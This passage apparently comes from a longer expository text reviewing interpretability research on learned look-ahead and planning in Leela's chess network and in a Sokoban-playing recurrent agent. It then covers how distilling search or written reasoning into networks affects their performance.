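In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a tiny network with 390,000 weights could solve, which probably need only simple patterns. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong, because they would not have known which continuation to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles remained, so the results concern only sharp tactical positions that the network handles well.

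In one of these puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6. Black must take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the square h4 already affects the network's choice of the knight move.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on an altered copy, for example with a pawn missing or a piece on another square. They chose alterations that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network's choice, so that simple pattern matching would not detect the difference. Then they ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If this made the network less likely to choose the winning move, that square must have held information the network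 needed.

The altered square matters most in the early layers, the square where the third move will land stands out in the middle layers, and the square where the first move lands matters most in the last layers. Patching the third-move square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a fall of 1.88 would turn 50 per cent into 13 per cent. Patching the most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50 per cent into 37 per cent.

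They next looked for the route this information takes by ablation, switching off parts of the network to see what changes. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

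Another 78 heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the type of piece making that move from carrying information out of its landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet.

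The last method was to train a probe, a small model that reads a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified with 92 per cent accuracy where the move two turns ahead would land. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, and patching can show that a square matters without showing what its activations represent. But together they are good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker when the two squares differed.

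### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The landing square of the fifth move had a clear effect in many puzzles. The landing square of the seventh had a small effect, and a probe found it only slightly more often than in a random network. The network therefore seems to look ahead about seven moves at most, and usually fewer.

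The depth also depended on the kind of tactic. A future move mattered most when the opponent had just captured the player's last-moved piece and the player continued on another square, and least when the player recaptured on the square of the opponent's reply. L12H12 tended to respond to the same pattern whether it came at the start of a line or two moves later, which suggests a mechanism more general than a store of separate positions. But L12H12 was most active in lines that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more active in other lines.

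Cruz also looked for signs that the network looks ahead along more than one line. This required puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and predicted with high confidence how play would continue after either. Only about 600 of the four million puzzles on Lichess qualified. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. L12H12 carried information backwards within each line separately.

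So the network can represent two lines at once, but this doesn't show that it compares them. Move probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers one candidate's probability raises the other's. Two independent pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, would produce the same result.

### Solutions that the last layer discards

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined the network's failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026). They passed the activations after each layer to the network's usual output, leaving out everything later layers would have added. This gives the move the network would favour if its calculation stopped at that layer.

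In many of the puzzles the network fails, the correct move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, is the top choice at a middle or late layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and found them in every Leela network they tested. In one such puzzle, the solution is a queen sacrifice, which has a probability of 57.0 per cent just before the last layer. The last layer reduces this to 36.0 per cent and raises a quiet pawn move from 8.9 to 36.1 per cent, so the network plays the pawn move.

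The researchers selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles for closer study, leaving out mates in one and keeping only those in which the network confidently played the rest of the winning line once the first move had been made for it. The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3 per cent of these puzzles, but the network plays a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of them.

The look-ahead mechanism seems to work even in puzzles the network fails to solve. Patching the third move's landing square has the same kind of effect as in solved puzzles. Probes identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

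Look-ahead also helps produce the solution that later disappears. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the one important weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other weights. Cutting a similar weight in another head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These figures are lower bounds, because information can take other routes, but it is unclear how many of the solutions come from look-ahead rather than simpler patterns.

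### A preference for safe play

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of position each layer favours. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as the safety of a player's king. If $c(s)$ is the score of position $s$, $s_m$ the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to that move, the layer's preference for the feature is

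$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m)-c(s)].$$

If a layer assigns 60 per cent probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40 per cent to one that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and making threats. The later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

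Sandmann and colleagues then tried to reverse this shift by steering, or adding a fixed pattern to a network's activations as it runs. They calculated a pattern that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats and added it just before the last layer. They had chosen the setting on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, where the steered network solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129 that it had solved without steering. Steering recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

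Part of this gain may arise because puzzles usually reward forcing moves, so almost any push towards aggression should raise the score. Steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the ordinary puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, so it does more than uncover hidden solutions. But random patterns had much less effect. When Sandmann and colleagues steered at an early layer instead, about three-quarters of the improvement on recovered puzzles still appeared only in the last layer, where the network normally drops the solution. A learned preference for safety therefore probably causes much of the forgetting, although they have not identified the mechanism behind it.

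That preference is probably useful in ordinary games, because the last layer makes play much stronger overall. In a tournament, the full network was rated 2268, while a player that stopped one layer early was rated 1670.

Training did not directly teach the network to reject these solutions either. Leela's network learns to reproduce the results of tree search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, using the same settings as in training. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search went to the correct move. The network would therefore have learned to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and a preference that suited the training games carried over to positions where it was wrong.

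### Evaluating the result of a move

On the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent, although every puzzle is winning. The average rises to 75.6 per cent for the positions after the solution. When Sandmann and colleagues compared the positions that result from different moves, the value output was highest for the one after the solution in 97.0 per cent of the puzzles.

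The low first estimate is consistent with the network's move probabilities, since most of the probability goes to moves that don't win. Weighting the network's estimates for the positions after each legal move by these probabilities gives an average winning chance of 23.0 per cent, close to the 21.6 per cent the network gives directly.

A very small external search should therefore often repair the mistake, and it does. The table shows how often Leela plays the correct first move in forgotten puzzles, by the number of positions it may search. The last column is for a version that takes its move probabilities from just before the last layer.

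| Positions searched | Normal network | Last layer left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With no search, the version of the network that leaves out the last layer solves only 76.7 per cent of the puzzles that the normal network gets right.

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was much harder to fix because its network kept misevaluating the position until shortly before the capture, whereas Leela's network usually evaluates the position correctly as soon as the first move is played.

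The forgotten puzzles show that finding an algorithm in a network does not establish that the algorithm controls the network's action. An analyst who had traced the look-ahead for the queen sacrifice would have expected the network to play it. Someone who saw only the pawn move might have concluded that the network couldn't find the sacrifice. Similarly, an agent that fails to take the open route in a detour test may still have found it.

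### Look-ahead is not yet search

To show that Leela's network compares lines, as a search does, researchers would have to find an internal evaluation for the end of each line. Blocking the final checkmate should lower that line's evaluation, and swapping the evaluations of two lines should reverse the network's choice between them. Jenner and colleagues traced only one line per puzzle. Cruz found two lines in some puzzles, but no evaluations attached to them.

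The forgotten puzzles are some evidence that the last layer does not reliably choose between moves by a comparison of this kind. If the network compared the position after the solution with the one after its own choice, and evaluated both as well as it does once they are on the board, it would nearly always choose the solution.

Jenner makes the same distinction between look-ahead and search in a 2024 post with the same title as the paper. The network might follow one promising line and, if it ends badly, fall back on a safe move without examining where that leads. Jenner strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares lines, but the evidence was anecdotal.

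In the comments on the post, a reader called p.b. doubted that the network looks ahead. It might instead have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file, and then learned the exceptions one by one. Such a network would also have to compute whether h4 was safe for the rook, so patching h4 would affect it in the same way. It would differ from a network with general look-ahead only on tactics missing from its training, which general look-ahead could still find.

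The reader proposed a test: train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, but leave one type of tactic out of the checkmate examples. A network that looks ahead could still find the mate by following its own predicted moves, whereas one that only recognises patterns would never have learned to connect that tactic with mate. Jenner replied that the network might pass anyway if the omitted tactic was narrow and the two predictions shared most of their computation. Jenner regards pattern recognition and look-ahead as the ends of a continuum and places Leela somewhere in the middle.

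The same attention heads work in many positions, which a list of memorised tactics would not explain, but they work much better for some tactics than for others. The Lichess puzzles contained no positions of another kind Cruz needed, so Cruz composed some in which either of two first moves forces mate on the player's next turn. In one fairly simple example, the network chose neither move. Head L12H12 still gave most weight to the squares of both mating lines, though only weakly. An exhaustive search three moves deep would have found both mates. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

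None of this work shows what goal the network pursues. The network estimates its chance of winning, but it chooses moves through a separate output, and no experiment here established that the choice depends on the estimate. Jenner thinks Leela's network could search without representing the goal of winning, and doubts that it has a general search procedure that someone could redirect to a new goal. Jenner also concedes that the results could not have shown whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something else that usually accompanies winning.

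## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without being given a planner

Leela's network learned to reproduce the results of a tree search, so some look-ahead in it is not very surprising. Researchers have found clearer signs of planning in much smaller networks that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards alone, with no search to imitate.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and open floor and has to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is stuck because the player can't get behind it, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. A box can also block a corridor that the player needs later. Blockhead could always put an unwanted block on the table, but a Sokoban player has no such safe move. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete,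 which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

### An agent with no model and no search

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. The researchers gave it neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure.

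Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers for neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It keeps the stored numbers from one move to the next, so an unfinished calculation can continue after the move.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. An agent that simulated possible futures with an explicit model solved 84 per cent, and a network built to mirror a planning algorithm solved 56 per cent. The layout of the memory matters. When Guez and colleagues replaced the square-by-square memory with an ordinary list of numbers, the success rate was 74 per cent.

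Guez and colleagues used the agent's behaviour to judge whether it plans. They argued that a planner should cope with a huge variety of situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. Their agent met the first two criteria well. Its success fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes. After training on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller network. But broad compiled skill could also produce these results, so the third criterion is the most informative.

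### Extra thinking time

To test for planning, the experimenters hold the agent still at the start of a level while its network keeps running on the same picture. The agent receives no new information about the level, so a lookup table would do no better after the delay. Guez and colleagues' agent improved by about 5 per cent on medium-difficulty levels, which they had selected because a weaker network failed them.

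In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained a network of the same design, with 1.29 million weights, and found a similar effect. Six extra steps raised its success rate on 50,000 medium-difficulty levels from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent, and longer delays brought no further gain. The agent solved 6.9 per cent of the levels only with the extra steps, but it also failed 2.2 per cent of levels that it had solved without them.

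Most of the rescued levels seem to be ones where the agent would otherwise have taken an easy reward too soon. In one, without extra steps, it began by pushing a box one square to the right, which made it impossible to get another box to its target. With six extra steps, it started with a different box and solved the level.

The agent also gained time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, and about three-quarters of the early ones disappeared when the agent had six extra steps to compute before its first move. When the experimenters replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

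Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also trained agents that could stand still. The less they penalized standing still, the more often the agents did it instead of walking in circles, while the total steps spent on both stayed roughly constant. Some circles are probably accidents, but most seem to serve as thinking time. They are worth the extra steps when they prevent a fatal mistake, but they waste steps on easy levels.

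A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post summarising the work, suggested that the agent might not use this time to plan, and that the extra steps might simply make the network deeper, allowing a more complex analysis of the current position without look-ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, a second target on the corridor's entrance and a second box next to it. Pushing the second box straight onto the second target earns a point but seals the corridor. To solve at least half the levels, their agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. One would expect this if a route has to spread back from the far end before it can affect the first move. A general analysis of the position would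 not obviously take longer for a longer corridor.

A network can also plan without being able to use extra time. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network that has no memory between moves, so it can't carry a calculation over from one move to the next.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues set three criteria of their own for what happens inside the agent. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

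They looked for two pieces of information about each square. One is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which side. The other is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. As with Leela, the researchers used probes to read this information. For each value $k$, a probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, which it multiplies by the 32 numbers $g$ that a layer stores for the square:

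$$l_k = w_k^\top g.$$

The probe predicts the value with the highest score $l_k$. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the stored numbers for the eight surrounding squares helped very little, so the network apparently stores its plan for each square in that square's own numbers.

When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, and several could grow at once. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, until they met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, which is often faster than searching from one end only.

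The agent sometimes drops plans that would not work, which is evidence that it evaluates them. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the agent unable to get behind it or to reach another box. Within a few ticks, the agent switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

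Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new plan around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of their five examples and kept its old plan in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. They chose these examples from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so the results don't show how often the agent replans successfully.

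### Steering the agent

To test the third criterion, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They added a probe's weights to the stored numbers for a square,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

which pushes the network towards the value $k$ there. They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally it took the short one. The researchers wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. The table compares probes trained on the agent with random ones of similar size.

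| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely across the random probes, so the gap for box routes in the first layer is not very convincing. The other gaps are large enough to show that the agent follows the plan decoded by the probes.

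The same method could also improve the agent's play. Without extra thinking time, the agent solved none of another 200 levels, each with a corridor it must not block. Writing in a single arrow, such as one that takes the agent into the corridor, let it solve many of them. The arrow gave the network a result it would otherwise have needed more time to compute.

### One level, from first plan to revised plan

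*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced these plans to the network's weights. The network stores 96 numbers for each square, 32 in each layer, which the researchers call channels. They found that 59 of these channels hold the plan. A high value in a square's "box-right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. Wiping what the 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the agent's success by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

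Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network built a plan on a 20-by-20 level. The network starts one path at the box and another at the target, and its weights extend each path square by square. The path from the target soon reaches a junction where it can continue upwards or turn left. This path runs backwards, so if it goes up, the agent will later push the box down. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, and competing directions on the same square suppress each other, so the path goes up. It reaches a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall.

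That wall produces strongly negative values in the channel. The weights that extended the path carry these values back along it, erasing it square by square. At the junction, the upward direction weakens until it no longer suppresses the left turn. The path then grows to the left and joins the one coming from the box, which completes the revised plan.

To check this explanation, the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive. The network then failed to backtrack and drew a route straight through the wall. They made the same kind of change in 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. This kept the plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for the channels that hold later moves and in 48.9 per cent for the channels that hold the next few moves. Negative values in the second group of channels also have other uses, which may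 explain the lower figure.

Four other networks, trained separately, developed the same main parts. Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason.

### Boards larger than those in training

The last stage of the network, which turns the plan into a move, works only on boards of the training size. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced it with a simpler readout that works on any size. Without retraining the rest, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger. The new readout gave the same move as the original stage only 77.9 per cent of the time on medium-difficulty levels, so it probably caused some of the failures.

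The researchers exposed a fault in the planning itself with simpler levels, each with one long zig-zag route and no strategic difficulty. The agent solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much extra time it had. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values along a path weaken as it gets longer. Training had made the weights only as strong as small boards required. The signal faded in a similar way in Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats when their maze was too large.

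Multiplying the weights that update the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the level with the two walls. Larger factors could make it get stuck on a wrong path, unable to backtrack. An ordinary breadth-first search wouldn't need this adjustment, because it marks every square it reaches equally strongly.

### A search that training compiled

This agent's search is itself a compiled skill. Training produced a procedure for finding routes, and the weights that implement it stay fixed during play. The network works out the routes themselves as it plays, over several ticks and often several moves, and revises them when a wall gets in the way. It failed on the zig-zag levels because the procedure has a limited range, which more time before choosing a move could not extend.

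The network compares routes crudely. It discards those that run into walls, and where two remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Strength does not reliably reflect length, as Taufeeque and colleagues showed by planting two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter. Normally the agent takes short routes because they connect first.

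Training penalized every step, but the plan contains no measure of how many steps it takes. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They cite this difference as a harmless example of a mesa-optimizer valuing something other than its training reward.

### Boxes on targets

The agent represents its goal in a fuller sense than the chess transformer, which only estimated its chance of winning. Eight of its channels mainly mark where the targets are, and the paths that determine its moves start from those squares. Bush and colleagues showed their agent levels in which it had no position on the board and could not act. It still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the plan later faded.

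Moving a target on the board changes where the agent pushes the boxes, but the agent's goal is harder to change. Bush and colleagues' interventions altered its route, but it still finished with every box on a target. Making it push boxes into corners instead would require altering the weights that start paths at targets, or feeding them a false signal. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post about an earlier network in the same line of research, describes a similar limit. That network can connect any two marked points in a maze but can pursue hardly any other goal.

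The agent would also fail a revaluation test in which filling a target no longer brought a reward. Adams and Dickinson's rats passed such a test. But the Sokoban network receives only the picture of the board, which contains no information about rewards, so it would keep pushing boxes onto targets until somebody retrained it.

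## Training a network on the results of search

The Sokoban agent learned to search without examples from an existing search. More often, developers run a search and train a network to reproduce its results, as they did for AlphaGo Zero and for the chess transformer that learned from Stockfish. Researchers call this distillation. The trained network acts much faster than the search, but it may not keep the search's ability to handle unfamiliar situations. Whether it does depends on the task and on whether the network learns only the search's answers or also the steps that led to them.

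### Switching off MuZero's planning

DeepMind's MuZero applies AlphaGo Zero's training loop to tasks whose rules the program has to learn. Its network predicts the reward and the next state after each action, and its tree search runs on these predictions. As in AlphaGo Zero, the search chooses the actions in both training and tests, and the network learns to predict the move probabilities that the search produces.

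Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses of search on and off separately in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their eight tasks were Sokoban, Go on a nine-by-nine board, the video games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the small maze game Minipacman, and three tasks controlling simulated bodies. When search was not used to choose actions, the network's own policy chose them. When search was not used to produce what the network learned from, a comparison one step deep produced it instead. The table gives median scores on a scale where an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

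| Use of tree search | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Supplying the probabilities to learn | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in tests | 100 |

A network that trained with search but acted without it performed about 90% as well as the full program. Search during tests was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum.

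The search used in training did not have to be deep, either. Looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search helped there. A shallow search can teach long-range play because the values at the ends of its branches reflect earlier training.

Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move. Beyond that, scores dropped sharply because the model's errors accumulated along the longer simulated paths. Searching with the game's exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes directly.

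An exact simulator was not enough because the search still relied on the learned policy and value function. Replacing the tree search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy, made performance collapse. In Sokoban, comparing the values of all five possible actions gave much worse play than following the policy. MuZero's value function had learned mainly from situations that its own good play led to, so its values for the results of poor moves were unreliable. Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks had learned from Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move, good or bad, and for them comparing values gave better play than following the policy.

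Hamrick and colleagues concluded that search can't make up for a policy and value function that fail in new situations, and that if the policy and value function do work there, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all. They also suspected that many of the standard tasks, perhaps even Sokoban, require less reasoning than they seem to, so search might have helped more on harder tasks.

### An exchange rate between training and search

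Jones (2021) measured how much extra training can replace search in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained programs like AlphaZero with different amounts of computation and then varied how much they searched when choosing a move. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play, until the search was down to a single position.

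If training computation grows by a factor of $k$, the search needed for the same strength therefore shrinks from $S$ to

$$S' = S\,k^{-\log_{10}15} \approx S\,k^{-1.18}.$$

Jones's programs searched 64 positions per move by default. With ten times the training, a network of the same size would need to search only 64 / 15, or about 4.3, to play equally well. With about 34 times the training, it would need to search only one, and search could not be reduced further. More training could still make the program stronger. Each tenfold increase in computation added roughly 500 Elo points until play was close to perfect, enough for an expected score of about 95 per cent against the earlier version.

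The exchange is worthwhile only if the program will play often enough. If the original training took as much computation as evaluating a billion positions (an invented figure), ten times the training would take another nine billion evaluations and save about 60 per move, so it would recover the extra computation after about 150 million moves. Jones's explanation for the exchange is similar: search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions that may arise.

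Language models provide a rough counterpart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on some science and mathematics tests, writing out reasoning before answering improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation.

Rates like these are averages over many games or questions, and they can be completely wrong for individual positions. For example, more of the same self-play would probably not have taught KataGo to save its rings of stones.

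### Learning the steps as well as the answer

The networks described so far learned from the results of a search. In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained transformers to write out the steps of a search by A\*, a standard search algorithm.

A\* keeps a list of places to explore. For each place, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then explores the place with the lowest total first. In a maze, the estimate is the number of rows and columns still to cross, ignoring walls. Suppose the courier is again heading for the junction two streets east, with the first street closed. The junction to the south is one street away and an estimated three from the destination, for a total of 4. From there, the next junction east also has a total of 4, while the next one south has a total of 6. A\* follows the junctions with a total of 4 to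 the destination and never explores beyond the one with a total of 6.

Lehnert and colleagues recorded each of these steps in a text called a trace. They trained "search-augmented" models to write the trace and then the route, and "solution-only" models to write just the route. All the models started from random weights and received only a description of the maze.

With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the search-augmented models still did well, while the solution-only models did much worse. A search-augmented model with 15 million weights beat a solution-only model with 175 million. In more than 90 per cent of unseen mazes, search-augmented models reproduced A\*'s trace, often thousands of symbols long, without error. Their performance also declined less than that of the solution-only models as the mazes grew larger.

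The advantage was smaller in Sokoban. The researchers used seven-by-seven levels with two boxes and tested the models on 200 new ones:

| Model | Weights | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search-augmented | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solution only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Search-augmented | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
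| Solution only | About 750 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

A large enough model trained only on solutions solved as many levels as the others, so the traces mainly helped smaller models and made optimal solutions more common. Every model's score is higher than it would be with a single attempt, because a level counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. The researchers also left out levels whose traces were longer than 10,000 symbols, where search might have mattered most.

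Lehnert and colleagues made Searchformer by further training a search-augmented model to search less. They had the model write 32 traces for each training level. If the shortest trace that led to an optimal solution was shorter than the original, they trained the model on it instead. After three rounds, the model's traces were on average 26.8 per cent shorter than A\*'s. It had learned to skip some of the places A\* would have explored, so training had compiled part of the search, but the model still wrote out the rest.

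A solution-only model has to choose the first move in one forward pass, however complicated the maze, whereas a search-augmented model can first use thousands of passes to generate a search trace. Each pass has to produce only the next small step, and the trace can be longer for a harder maze. If the model has learned the search procedure, it should also be able to apply it to unfamiliar mazes.

### Traces from the wrong maze

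In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) doubted that such models learn the procedure. They trained transformers on 500,000 mazes without loops, each 30 squares across. A model trained only on solutions found a valid route in 10.0 per cent of new mazes, while one trained on correct A\* traces did so in 79.9 per cent. They then shuffled the traces so that each maze kept its correct route but had another maze's trace. The model trained on these irrelevant traces succeeded in 83.3 per cent.

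The irrelevant, shuffled traces helped even more when models trained on mazes with randomly placed walls were tested on unfamiliar, cave-like ones. The model trained on correct traces solved 62.1 per cent of these mazes, and the model trained on shuffled traces solved 95.4 per cent.

Models trained on correct traces did not gain A\*'s generality either. The model trained on mazes without loops solved none of the cave-like or random-wall mazes, although A\* works the same way on all of them. Another model, trained on mazes for which A\* needs 1,000 to 3,500 symbols, solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes in that range but only 16.2 per cent of harder mazes that need 4,000 to 4,500.

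Writing a trace, even an irrelevant one, gives a transformer extra forward passes in which it may compute the route internally. A written search is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from that search. But the model trained on correct traces may still have used them. In the mazes without loops, 97.7 per cent of its valid routes came after an entirely valid trace. To test whether the model used its traces, an experimenter could alter one partway through and see if the route changes to match, much as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's internal plan.

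Further training can also weaken the link between trace and answer. Valmeekam and colleagues took the model trained on random walls and correct traces and rewarded it for solving mazes. Its success on mazes with random walls rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its valid routes that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

### From written reasoning to direct answers

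Many language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them slow and expensive to run. Developers can train a model to give the final answers directly.

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Training on R1's full reasoning raised the small model's score from 29.0 to 37.6 per cent, with responses averaging 8,741 tokens (words or parts of words). Training on the final answers alone raised it to 34.0 per cent, with responses averaging 321 tokens. This was more than half the gain, with responses about one twenty-seventh as long. But the model trained on answers alone could no longer benefit from extra time. When the researchers told it to think carefully, it wrote somewhat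 more and scored 32.4 per cent.

Duan, Lin and colleagues found in *General Decision Models* (2026) that how much of the benefit of reasoning a direct answer keeps depends on what the reasoning was for. They had the language model Qwen3.8-27B write two chains of reasoning for each of about 39,000 questions, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the possible answers at the end of each chain. They then trained the same model to produce those averages in one forward pass.

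The trained model answered 79.2 per cent of a broad set of test questions correctly, nearly matching the original model, which scored 79.5 per cent with long reasoning and 73.8 per cent without reasoning. The trained model generally kept most of the benefit of reasoning when the task was to choose a label, such as the emotion in a message, but it kept a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

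Duan and colleagues explain that reasoning about a label mostly consists of weighing the evidence for each option, and that one pass through the network can produce the result. Harder questions need a chain of intermediate results, which one pass does not reproduce even after the network is trained on the final answer.

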